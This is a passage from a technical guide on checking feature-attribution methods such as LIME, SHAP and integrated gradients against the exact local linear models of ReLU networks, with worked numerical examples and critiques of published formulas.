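Early work measured the size of regions indirectly, by counting how many a dataset occupies. In 2018, Chu and colleagues found 266 activation patterns in use, an average of about 75 training points per region. They also trained networks with 10 hidden units on pairs of clothing categories, using 8,000 images for each pair. The images of ankle boots and bags produced 78 of the 1,024 possible patterns, and those of coats and pullovers produced 23.

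Chu and colleagues trained a second version of the coat and pullover network with its weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse. A single region then held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. For these images, the exact local model nearly describes the entire classifier.

Two years later, Sudjianto and colleagues got very different numbers from larger networks. Their counts for the FICO credit data imply that at least 6,900 or so of the 7,423 regions in use contained exactly one training example. Sudjianto and colleagues report the share of regions whose examples either number just one or all belong to one class:

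| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Regions in use | One example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 35 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Two concentric circles | 2 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |

House price is continuous, so for that dataset the percentage refers to regions with a single example. The other two percentages are harder to interpret, because a region well inside one class can hold many examples.

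These counts cover only regions that contain data. In 2026 Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of small networks trained to classify points from three synthetic clusters. The networks had four hidden layers of 16 units, and they averaged about 2,100 regions with two input features and about 5 million with five. In the five-feature case, regions had 9.8 neighbours on average, just under the limit of 10. Gaines and Bi could not enumerate every region of the house-price network, and stopped the search after 8 million.

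Gaines and Bi also measured volumes, but we can learn little from an average volume about the region around a typical data point. In the two-feature networks with four layers, about 94% of the regions were bounded, with an average area of 28. Multiplying the averages gives a total of roughly 56,000 square units, but the cluster centres all came from a square with an area of 100, so most of the measured area must lie far from the data. Volume is also a poor guide to width, because a region can be very large and still so thin that every point in it is close to an edge. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the volume of a region did not closely track its inradius, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it.

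In all three of Gaines and Bi's networks for real datasets, regions that contain data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, the limit on the average. In the two classifiers, these regions were also unbounded more often than regions without data, but in the house-price network they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier's complexity is concentrated between the classes, which leaves many data points in the outer regions. They could not fully explain the higher neighbour counts.

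### Comparing local and global accuracy

For each region, Sudjianto and colleagues' package Aletheia gives the mean and standard deviation of the true outcomes and two measures of accuracy. Local accuracy is how well the region's linear model predicts outcomes for the examples inside the region, and global accuracy is how well the same model predicts them for the whole training set.

For classifiers the measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For regression it is the mean squared error, where lower is better. The largest region in three of their networks had these results:

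| Dataset | Examples in the region | Measure | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 62 | AUC | 0.737 | 0.498 |
| Boston house prices | 20 | Mean squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0364 |
| Home lending | 2,303 | AUC | 0.791 | 0.834 |

On the circles data, the local model is useless outside its region, as expected, since the true boundary is a closed curve. On the home lending data, it ranks borrowers better over the whole dataset than inside its own region, probably because borrowers within a region are more alike and so harder to rank. The home lending network was also much smaller, with 10 hidden units and 62 regions in use. Of those regions, 14 held only one example or only one class.

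Both measures compare a local model's predictions with the recorded outcomes, not with the network's outputs. Inside its region, a local model reproduces the network exactly, even if the network predicts badly. To test how well the local model approximates the network outside that region, a tester can use Aletheia's procedure but replace the recorded outcomes with the network's outputs.

A local model's slope comes from the network's weights, so it is equally exact whether the region contains one example or a thousand. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the local models of very small regions unreliable. This is a fair concern for someone who wants to learn about credit risk, since a slope that applies to one borrower may not hold for borrowers in general, but it doesn't make the local model a weaker reference for checking explanations.

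### What to record for each input

The boundary distance is most useful in units that relate to the data. If the features have different scales, a natural choice is to measure each change in standard deviations of that feature, which means multiplying each entry of a_i by the feature's standard deviation before taking the dual norm. Suppose that in the example network x1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and x2 has one of 0.1. At (1, 0.6), the boundary of h1 is still the nearest, at 0.78 standard deviations. The boundary of g2 was the second nearest in the original units but becomes the furthest, at 3.5, because it depends only on x2, which varies little. For images, one grey level is a sensible unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels and the boundary distance, measured as the largest change to any one pixel, is below 1/255, changing pixels by one grey level can be enough to leave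 the region.

It helps to compare the boundary distance with two other lengths. The first is the distance to the nearest other data point. If the boundary distance is greater, that point must be in the same region. Otherwise, it may or may not be. The second is the typical distance at which the explanation method samples. If this is many times the boundary distance, the explanation may describe several regions at once.

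The formula assumes that features can change continuously and without limit. But a pixel can't go below 0 or above 1, and a yes/no feature has no values in between, so the nearest boundary point may not be a valid input. The boundary distance is still a lower limit on how far away a valid input with a different activation pattern can be. For yes/no features, flipping each one and checking whether the activation pattern changes is more informative.

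The tester should also record how many data points share the input's region, preferably with separate totals for training and test data. This requires only a forward pass for each point and a count of the points whose activation pattern matches the input's. Neither this count nor the boundary distance can replace the other, since an input can be close to the edge of a region that holds thousands of points, or far from every edge but alone in its region because data is scarce there.

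It also helps to record which unit sets the boundary distance and whether the output is sensitive to that unit, since a nearby boundary with zero sensitivity is harmless. Gaines and Bi's open-source package relucent computes regions and their geometry for PyTorch networks, so a tester doesn't have to write the inequalities by hand.

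## Choosing the quantity an explanation should match

A tester can calculate several different but correct quantities for each feature from the slope and constant of the exact local model. LIME estimates one of these quantities and SHAP estimates another. Before comparing an explanation with the exact model, the tester has to work out which quantity the explanation method would return if it made no approximation error.

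### Effects and contributions

The "importance" of a feature can mean two things, even for a linear function. Monke and colleagues call them the feature effect, which is how much the output changes per unit increase in the feature, and the feature contribution, which is how much the feature adds to one prediction. In their method, the effect of feature i is w_i and its contribution is w_i x_i, so a feature with a large effect contributes nothing if its value is zero.

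A contribution also needs a starting point. The product w_i x_i measures from zero, whereas integrated gradients and SHAP measure from a baseline.

Applying a method by hand to an affine function w·x + b helps identify the quantity it targets, because the function has no nonlinearity that could cause an error.

| Method | Value for feature i | The values add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | w_i | nothing in particular |
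| Gradient times input | w_i x_i | f(x) − b |
| Integrated gradients, or Shapley values from one baseline r | w_i (x_i − r_i) | f(x) − f(r) |
| SHAP with a background dataset, independent features | w_i (x_i − mean of x_i) | f(x) − average output |
| LIME, raw features | w_i | nothing in particular |
| LIME, discretised features | w_i × (mean of x_i inside its bin − mean outside it) | nothing in particular |

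Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a row because an affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so it doesn't matter which route leads from r to x. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that the two methods also agree on any sum of differentiable functions of single features, and on plain products of features. They disagree on max(x1, x2), which a ReLU network can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1), with the origin as baseline, integrated gradients gives (2, 0), because x1 is the larger feature all along the straight path. The Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5), because one of the inputs they use is (0, 1), where x2 is larger. (Feng and colleagues print the condition for x1 to get the credit as x1 + x2 > 0, but it should be x1 > x2.)

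The SHAP row assumes independent features. A variant called SHAPR instead estimates the likely values of the missing features from the known ones. Suppose f = x1 and x2 is always an exact copy of x1. Knowing x2 then reveals the output, so this kind of SHAP gives x2 half of the credit, although its weight is zero. Computing a reference for such a method therefore requires the data as well as the network's weights.

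With raw features, LIME's regression recovers w if the outputs it samples come from an affine function. This requires turning off feature selection and keeping the regularisation very weak, because regularisation shrinks the coefficients.

By default, LIME's software for tabular data instead sorts each continuous feature into bins, usually quartiles, and fits the regression to yes/no variables that record whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. Suppose the function is 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5 and the training values of x1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1.6, so that each bin is 0.4 wide. An input with x1 = 1 falls in the third bin, where the mean of x1 is 1.0. The mean across the other three bins is 0.733, so LIME's coefficient for x1 is about 3 × 0.267 = 0.8. For an input with x1 = 0.5, the means are 0.6 and 0.867, and the coefficient is about −0.8. The slope is 3 in both cases. The negative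 coefficient is correct, because the output tends to be lower in this bin than in the others, but anyone who compared it with the slope would wrongly count it as a sign error.

Discretised LIME gives every input in a bin the same coefficient, so the coefficients form flat steps when plotted against the feature. This would explain the plateaus Monke and colleagues saw when they ran LIME on a network trained to compute |x|. Testers should switch discretisation off when comparing LIME's coefficients with the slope, as Carmichael and Scheirer did.

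### Five correct answers at (1, 0.6)

The example network is not affine, so methods that share a row in the table can give different results. At (1, 0.6) its exact local model is 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.5, and five calculations give these values:

| Quantity | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | −3 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients from the origin | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
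| Shapley values from the origin | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values from (0.9, 0.5) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Gradient times input is 3 × 1 and −3 × 0.6.

Integrated gradients uses the path (α, 0.6α) from the origin, with α running from 0 to 1. On the first half of the path, only h1 and g2 are on, and the slope is (2, −2). At α = 0.5, g1 switches on and the slope becomes (3, −3). The unit h2 switches on at α = 0.625, but its two paths to the output cancel, so the slope stays the same. The average slope is therefore (2.5, −2.5). Multiplying its components by the changes in the two features, 1 and 0.6, gives (2.5, −1.5).

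The Shapley values from the origin require four outputs:

f(0, 0) = −0.3, f(1, 0) = 1.5, f(0, 0.6) = −0.3, f(1, 0.6) = 0.7

Switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.8 if x2 is still 0 and by 1.0 if x2 is already 0.6, an average change of 1.4. Switching x2 from 0 to 0.6 leaves the output unchanged if x1 is still 0 and lowers it by 0.8 if x1 is already 1, an average change of −0.4.

From the baseline (0.9, 0.5), the four outputs are

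f(0.9, 0.5) = 0.7, f(1, 0.5) = 1.0, f(0.9, 0.6) = 0.4, f(1, 0.6) = 0.7

Here x1 adds 0.3 and x2 subtracts 0.3 in either order. All four inputs are in the same activation region, so these values equal 3 × (1 − 0.9) and −3 × (0.6 − 0.5).

All of these answers are correct. The slope describes small changes around (1, 0.6). The values from (0.9, 0.5) explain why the output is the same at both points, since the effect of increasing x1 exactly offsets the effect of increasing x2. Both sets of values from the origin account for the rise in output from −0.3 to 0.7. The two sets differ because the Shapley calculation evaluates the network at (1, 0), where g2 is off and the output is 1.5, while the straight path does not go near that point.

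If a tester compared Shapley values computed from the origin with gradient times input, correct SHAP output would appear to be wrong by 1.6 on x1 and 1.4 on x2. The mismatch can also change how the features rank. The two slopes are equal in size, but x1 is well ahead of x2 in every calculation that starts from the origin.

### The constant term and the choice of zero

The contributions w_i x_i add up to f(x) − b. At (1, 0.6) they add up to 1.2, and adding the constant b = −0.5 gives the network's output of 0.7. Monke and colleagues treat the bias as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1, so b is that input's contribution. This is a sensible way to report b, because any rule for dividing it among the actual features would be arbitrary. It should not be left out, because it differs between regions. In the example network, it is −0.5 at (1, 0.6) and −1.5 at (1, 0.2).

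The split between the constant and the features also depends on where each feature has its zero. Suppose we record x1 as its difference from 1 and adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same. The input (1, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6), and the local model becomes 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 2.5. The slope hasn't changed, but the contribution of x1 has fallen from 3 to 0, and the constant has risen by 3. Switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius would change a temperature's contribution in the same way. Contributions measured from a baseline don't change, as long as the baseline is converted too.

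Changing only the size of a feature's unit, by contrast, changes its slope w_i but not its contribution w_i x_i. If a feature is in centimetres instead of metres, its slope is 100 times smaller and its value 100 times larger. Monke and colleagues write that the values from all methods depend on the scale of the features, and they normalise every feature to run from 0 to 1. For a fixed function, however, of these values, only the slopes depend on the scale. Normalisation changes the contributions because it also moves each feature's zero to its minimum, so w_i x_i becomes w_i (x_i − minimum of x_i) in the original units.

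Standardising a feature moves its zero to the mean, so gradient times input becomes w_i (x_i − mean of x_i), which is also what SHAP returns on an affine function. If the features of the example network had means of 0.9 and 0.5, gradient times input on the standardised features at (1, 0.6) would be (0.3, −0.3), the same as the Shapley values with (0.9, 0.5) as the baseline. Whether gradient times input is a good reference for SHAP can therefore depend on how the data were prepared.

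For |x|, Monke and colleagues found that SHAP's values differed from their own contributions by a constant 0.5, the average output, and matched once they corrected for this difference in baseline. They left the correction out of their error scores because they regard the intercept as part of how each method explains a prediction. That is reasonable for measuring how different two explanations will look to a user. But it is unfair to SHAP as a test of correctness, because the scores penalize an exact SHAP value for its baseline as much as they would penalize a wrong value for an error of that size.

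### The objection to using coefficients

Carmichael and Scheirer consider it inappropriate to treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer when judging methods such as LIME and SHAP. They report that Crabbé et al. and Lakkaraju et al. both did this in 2020. LIME's coefficients apply to standardised data, so they are in different units from the model's. SHAP returns contributions measured from a baseline rather than coefficients.

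In an earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Carmichael and Scheirer object to a related practice in Guidotti's benchmark for tabular data, which takes the gradient of a synthetic model as the true explanation. They point out that a feature can have a negative derivative and still make a positive contribution. This happens in the example network if we measure (1, 0.6) from the baseline (1.1, 0.7). The slope is (3, −3), but both features are 0.1 below their baselines, so the contributions are (−0.3, 0.3).

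Their repair converts every explanation into contributions measured from zero. For LIME, they divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value. For SHAP, they add back the average contribution that SHAP subtracts. On an affine function, adding it back turns w_i (x_i − mean of x_i) into w_i x_i, so LIME and SHAP have the same target as gradient times input.

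The objection is clearly right about SHAP. For LIME with raw features, only the units are wrong, and after the division its coefficients estimate the slope. Then multiplying them by x_i weakens the test, because a feature whose value is zero gets a perfect score however wrong its coefficient is. For a ReLU network, it is better to compare LIME's converted coefficients with w directly.

Carmichael and Scheirer apply the same correction to SHAPR. This is appropriate for their synthetic data because they draw the features independently. On real data with correlated features, SHAPR estimates a different quantity, so part of its measured error may only reflect that difference.

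The repair for SHAP also relies on the model being a sum of known terms, as in the additive models that Carmichael and Scheirer test. If a term combines two features, they compare the term's value with the sum of the explainer's contributions for both. They warn that this comparison becomes trivial when one term combines all the features, as in most deep networks. The example network's two features would form one group, so the test would only check that their contributions add up to the right total. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values from the origin would both pass, although they divide the total very differently.

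The exact local model has a separate term for each feature, but these terms may not resolve this difficulty. The SHAP correction averages over background data, most of which may lie in other regions, where the terms don't apply. With the origin as baseline, the local model's terms w_i r_i are zero, so adding them back leaves the Shapley values at (1.4, −0.4), while gradient times input is (3, −1.8). Changing the reference point can't remove this difference, because the Shapley values depend on what the network does outside the region.

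### When the local model gives exact SHAP values

Two papers from 2023 claim that exact SHAP values can be computed quickly from a ReLU network's local models. Villani and McBurney give the formula w_i (x_i − r_i) for a single baseline r. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) gives the equivalent formula for a background distribution, with the distribution's mean in place of r. If the formula applies, it replaces up to 2^d evaluations of the network with one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

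A Shapley value depends on the outputs at mixed inputs, which take some coordinates from x and the rest from r. Even if x and r are in the same region, a mixed input can be outside it. The region contains the straight segment between x and r, but the mixed inputs are the other corners of the box with x and r at opposite corners, and a region with slanted sides can leave out some of them.

This happens in the example network with x = (1, 0.9) and r = (0.7, 0.4). All four hidden units are on at both points, so x and r are in the same region as (1, 0.6).

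| Input | Network's output | Exact local model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0.4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | −0.5 | −1.1 |

At (0.7, 0.9), x2 is larger than x1, so h1 is off. The formula w_i (x_i − r_i) gives (0.9, −1.5), whereas the true Shapley values are

x1: ½ · [(1.3 − 0.4) + (−0.2 + 0.5)] = 0.6

x2: ½ · [(−0.5 − 0.4) + (−0.2 − 1.3)] = −1.2

Both answers add up to −0.6, the difference between f(x) and f(r), so checking the total doesn't reveal the mistake. Integrated gradients does give exactly (0.9, −1.5) here, because its path is the straight segment from r to x. Having x and r in the same region is enough for integrated gradients, but Shapley values also require every corner of the box to be in that region.

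Villani and McBurney include this requirement in their lemma, although their proof starts from the weaker assumption that x and r share a region. They acknowledge in an appendix that replacing features with baseline values will usually lead to another region, and they give a general formula for that case, which uses the local model of the region each mixed input falls in. The approach is valid, but the printed formula omits a term from their proof that accounts for the features already switched to their actual values. In the example above, the printed formula gives 1.95 for x1 instead of 0.6. Even the corrected formula saves no computation, because it uses each local model only to reproduce an output that the network gives in one forward pass.

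Villani and Schoots's proposition holds if, for every background point, all the mixed inputs stay in the same region as x, but they don't state this requirement. They assume only that x and the whole background distribution are in one region, and their proof covers only complete samples from the distribution, not mixtures of a sample and x. A distribution that always returns (0.7, 0.4) satisfies their assumptions and makes the example a counterexample to the proposition.

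Checking this doesn't require going through all 2^d corners. For unit i, whose pre-activation has the gradient a_i inside the region, the lowest value anywhere in the box is

z_i − Σ_j max(0, a_ij (x_j − r_j))

where z_i is its value at x and j runs over the features. If this is positive for every unit that is on, and the corresponding highest value is negative for every unit that is off, the whole box lies in the region. For h1 at (1, 0.9), the calculation is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the check fails. For (1, 0.6) and the baseline (0.9, 0.5), the lowest values for h1, h2, g1 and g2 are 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, so the formula is safe to use.

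The boundary distance gives an even quicker check. If every feature differs from its baseline by less than the boundary distance, measured as the largest change in any one feature, the box must be inside the region. At (1, 0.6) that distance is 0.2, and the baseline (0.9, 0.5) differs from that point by only 0.1 in each feature. A failed check doesn't prove the formula wrong, because neighbouring regions can have the same local model.

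With a typical background dataset the check will usually fail. In the FICO credit network that Sudjianto and colleagues studied, most occupied regions held a single training example, so almost every background point would be in a different region from the input. The tester can then compute the Shapley values from their definition, using the network's outputs at all the mixed inputs. With one baseline, this takes about a million forward passes for 20 features, which is manageable, but 34 billion for the 35 features of the credit data. Alternatively, the tester can run SHAP with a baseline close enough to pass the check. This tests whether the software estimates Shapley values accurately, but it doesn't validate the explanations the software produces with its usual background data.

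### Which output of a classifier to explain

A classifier with several classes has one logit per class. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can depend on a feature in ways that never affect the prediction. The difference between the logits for classes A and B is unaffected by such shifts. It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and in each region it is affine with slope w_A − w_B.

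Suppose the example network had a second output, 2·g1, and that f and 2·g1 were the logits of classes A and B. At (1, 0.6), the slope of f is (3, −3) and the slope of 2·g1 is (6, 2). An explanation of A's logit would correctly give x1 a positive sign. But B's logit rises twice as fast with x1, so increasing x1 makes class A less likely. The slope of A's logit minus B's is (−3, −5), which gives x1 the negative sign needed to explain why the network prefers one class to the other.

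With more than two classes, the tester has to choose one to compare against, and the class with the second-highest logit is a natural choice. With a single sigmoid output, there is no class to choose, because the logit is already the log odds. Most explanation methods don't have to be rerun for the difference between two logits, A and B. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values for A − B equal those for A minus those for B, provided both use the same baseline.

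Mismatches often arise because the explanation method receives probabilities while the reference describes logits. LIME's software expects probabilities from a classifier, but a tester can run it in regression mode to explain a logit or a difference of logits. The SHAP library explains whatever output the user passes to it.

An explanation of a probability can't be converted into an explanation of the logit. If f is the logit of a two-class problem, the four outputs used for the Shapley values from the origin become probabilities of 0.426, 0.818, 0.426 and 0.668. The Shapley values of the probability are then (0.317, −0.075). The contribution of x1 is 4.2 times as large in magnitude as that of x2, compared with 3.5 times for the logit, so no single scaling factor relates the two explanations.

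The gradient of the probability p is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), a factor that depends on the input. The factor is 0.22 at (1, 0.6), but only about 0.0025 at an input where the logit is 6. An explanation fitted to probabilities can therefore show almost no effect for any feature at a confident prediction, even where the logit is as steep as anywhere else. This is correct for the probability, which barely changes there, but it would appear as a large error in a comparison with w.

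## Why sampled and averaged explanations differ from the exact slope

Even when an explanation method is meant to estimate the slope and is applied to the right output, its result can differ from w. LIME and SmoothGrad evaluate the network at many points around the input, while integrated gradients and SHAP evaluate it at points between the input and a baseline. If those points lie in several activation regions, the result mixes the slopes of those regions.

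### A line fitted across one bend

A single unit, ReLU(t), has slope 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t. Suppose we draw samples evenly from a window of half-width h centred at t0 and fit a straight line by least squares. This is LIME in its simplest form, with one raw feature and equal weights. Where the bend falls in the window depends on u = t0/h. At u = 0 the bend is in the middle, and at u = 1 it is at the left edge.

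The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. If we write each sample as t = h(u + s), with s spread evenly between −1 and 1, this becomes

slope = ∫ s · max(0, u + s) ds / ∫ s² ds

The output is zero when s is below −u, so the top integral runs from −u to 1 and equals 1/3 + u/2 − u³/6. The bottom integral is 2/3. For any u between −1 and 1,

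slope = (2 + 3u − u³) / 4

At u = 0.1 the fitted slope is 0.575, while the exact slope is 1. They agree at u = 1, where the whole window is on one side of the bend. Since the formula depends only on the ratio t0/h, shrinking the window helps little if the input is very close to the bend. For example, at u = 0.01 the fitted slope is 0.508, and halving the window raises it only to 0.515.

Integrating by parts shows that the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes inside the window. The weight is ¾(1 − s²), which is largest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. A plain average of the gradients gives (1 + u)/2, or 0.55 at u = 0.1. When the window only just crosses the bend, the fitted slope is much closer to the exact slope than the plain average is. At u = 0.9, the fitted slope is 0.993 and the plain average is 0.95.

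The formula extends to any one-input ReLU network, because the network's output is a straight line plus a sum of such bends, and the fit to a sum is the sum of the fits. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) has bends at 0 and 1. At x = 2, with samples from 0 to 4, u is 1 for the first bend and 0.5 for the second, so the fitted slopes are 1 and 0.844. The combined slope is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.844 = −0.53, which is the LIME value given in the first section.

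### Widening the window in the example network

At (1, 0.2) the exact slope of the example network is (3, 1). The nearest boundary is at x2 = 0.25, where g2 switches on and the slope becomes (3, −3). As long as neither feature changes by more than 0.1, no other unit switches, and the output is

3·x1 + x2 − 1.5 − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.25)

For a square window of half-width 0.1, u is −0.5 and the ReLU term has a fitted slope of 0.156. The coefficient of x2 is therefore 1 − 4 × 0.156 = 0.375. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows, all for an unlimited number of samples:

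| Half-width | Activation patterns | Samples outside the input's region | Fitted line | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 50% | (2.81, −0.45) | (2.75, −0.75) |
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% | (3, 0.375) | (3, 0) |
| 0.06 | 2 | 8% | (3, 0.92) | (3, 0.67) |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0% | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

With the widest window, both methods give x2 the opposite sign from the exact slope. At a half-width of 0.1, the average gradient for x2 is zero, although the slope in x2 is either 1 or −3 everywhere in the window.

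The last column shows SmoothGrad with uniform noise. In general, SmoothGrad converges to the average of the region slopes, weighted by the probability that a noisy copy of the input lands in each region. The noise is usually Gaussian, so it is unbounded. With a standard deviation of 0.05, equal to the distance to the boundary, about 16% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.2) leave the region, and the coefficient of x2 is about 0.36.

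A tester can limit in advance the share of noisy copies that leave the region. Every copy that leaves breaks at least one unit's inequality, so the share is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each inequality. In a network with 160 hidden units, fewer than 1 copy in 20,000 leaves if the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one fifth of the Euclidean distance to the boundary.

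### LIME's kernel width

LIME weights its samples by their closeness to the input, using a kernel whose width the user can set. With the default software for tabular data, even a narrow kernel does not recover the slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed LIME mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each feature, LIME picks one of four bins at random and draws a value from it, so the samples cover the whole range of the training data. The kernel gives each sample the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features whose bin differs from the input's and ν is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a sample whose bin differs from the input's for every feature still gets 51% of the full weight. With ten features, only about one sample in a million shares all the input's bins, and LIME draws 5,000 samples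 by default.

The default explanation is therefore hardly local. As the kernel width grows, each coefficient approaches the average output when the feature is in the input's bin minus the average output when it is not. Both averages cover all the bins of the other features, so they include outputs from any activation regions in those bins.

A very narrow kernel can instead make every coefficient zero. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found this at a width of 0.1 when explaining a random forest trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients always go to zero as the width shrinks, but this can't be true of plain least squares, because their own formula for a linear function doesn't contain the width. The zeros probably come from LIME's ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and dominates the fit when the samples outside the input's bins have almost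 no weight.

Between these extremes, the width can change the explanation substantially. Gaudel et al. found that increasing it from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign. Gaudel et al. give the default width as 0.75, but an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg gives 0.75d, so a tester should record the width that the installed version uses.

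Some of these effects come from LIME's binning of the inputs, not from mixing regions. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg applied a slightly modified LIME to the linear function 10·x1 − 10·x2. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and the second vanished at a width of 0.53. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so the binning must be responsible. With LIME's default weights, the width does not affect the coefficients for a linear function, but the number of bins does. For an input near the centre of evenly spread training data, going from four bins to five reduced every coefficient almost to zero.

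Testing LIME against w requires sampling close to the input as well as turning off the binning, but at close range even the default ridge penalty distorts the result. With 5,000 equally weighted samples in a window of half-width h, a penalty of 1 multiplies each coefficient by about q/(q + 1), where q = 5,000·h²/3. At (1, 0.2) with h = 0.05, all the samples are in the right region, but the penalty shrinks the coefficients from (3, 1) to (2.42, 0.81). Halving h would reduce them to about half their correct size.

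### Averages along a path and over mixed inputs

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input, weighting each region's slope by the share of the line in that region. For the input (1, 0.6), with the origin as baseline, the average was (2.5, −2.5).

Since the gradient is constant on each stretch between boundaries, the average can be computed exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) does this with an algorithm called ExactLine, which follows the line through the network layer by layer and records every point where a unit switches. Adding up slope times distance travelled over all the stretches then gives integrated gradients without sampling error. ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

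Software usually approximates the average from evenly spaced points instead. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the resulting error on three networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images. Following the usual advice, they used enough points for the contributions to add up to roughly the right total, and still found average relative errors of 25% to 45%. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, was much more accurate with fewer points.

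Even in the example network, the choice of points changes the average. The common scheme starts at the baseline, so with five points it uses 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to (1, 0.6). At the origin, the pre-activation of h1 is zero, and standard software returns a gradient of (0, 0). The five gradients for x1 are therefore 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.0 instead of 2.5. Using the midpoints of the four quarters of the path gives exactly 2.5.

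SHAP also averages slopes, but along the edges of the box whose opposite corners are the baseline and the input. For x1 at (1, 0.6), the average slopes along two edges are 1.8 and 1.0, and their mean is the Shapley value, 1.4.

The corners of this box can be far from any real data. Suppose x2 was always about 0.6 times x1 in the training data. The line from the origin to (1, 0.6) then passes through typical inputs, but (1, 0) and (0, 0.6) are unlike anything the network was trained on. The network's outputs at those two corners are largely arbitrary, yet they affect the Shapley values as much as the outputs at the other two.

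KernelSHAP doesn't correct for unrealistic mixed inputs. It weights each one only by how many of its features come from the input rather than the baseline (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022, *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*). With ten features, a mixture with one feature from the input gets 70 times the weight of one with five, however unrealistic either may be. LIME has a similar problem because it samples each feature independently and ignores any correlations between them.

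Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on simulated data and found only modest differences between Shapley values and integrated gradients. But they drew the features independently, so every combination of values was realistic. The differences could be larger when features are strongly correlated.

### Eight methods as fits to different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight explanation methods, including all of those above, as ways of fitting a linear model to the network. The methods differ in where the linear model must match the network and whether it must match the outputs or the gradients.

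| Method | Where the model has to match | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, as the factor approaches 1 | Gradients |
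| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Input with some features set to zero | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The row for LIME describes a version that removes features, which LIME's default software for tabular data does not do. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time. Integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply gradients by the feature values.

On this account, averages keep appearing because the mean of many gradients is the single slope that matches them with the smallest total squared error. Matching outputs under Gaussian noise leads to the same mean, and Han and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues with the proof that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree in expectation. With evenly spread noise, the slopes of the fitted lines differ from the average gradients, as they do at (1, 0.2).

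Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Unless the network is itself linear, any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other neighbourhood. Its error there is at least the worst-case error of the best single linear model for the entire input space. This applies even to the exact local model. The one at (1, 0.2) matches the network exactly inside its region, but it predicts 2.1 at (1, 0.6), where the network outputs 0.7.

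The theorem has consequences for indirect tests of explanations, which can favour methods whose own samples resemble the test's alterations. In one such test, Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured the change in the output of a network that predicts life expectancy. When they set those features to zero, the methods that scale or remove features did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

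### The shrinking-window test

When an explanation differs from w, the tester needs to know whether the cause is mixing, too few samples or a mistake. The tester first runs the network on the method's own samples and records their activation patterns. The share of samples that match the input's pattern is the most useful number, because in a large network nearly all the rest may have patterns of their own. A low share doesn't prove that mixing caused the difference, since neighbouring regions can have the same local model. The tester can find out whether it did by comparing the gradients at the samples.

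Next, the tester repeats the explanation with different random seeds. Sampling noise varies between seeds and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but bias remains however many samples are used. Suppose SmoothGrad uses 50 copies of (1, 0.2) with added noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The coefficient of x2 then varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 5,000 copies, the standard deviation falls to 0.024, but the results still centre on 0, while the exact slope is 1.

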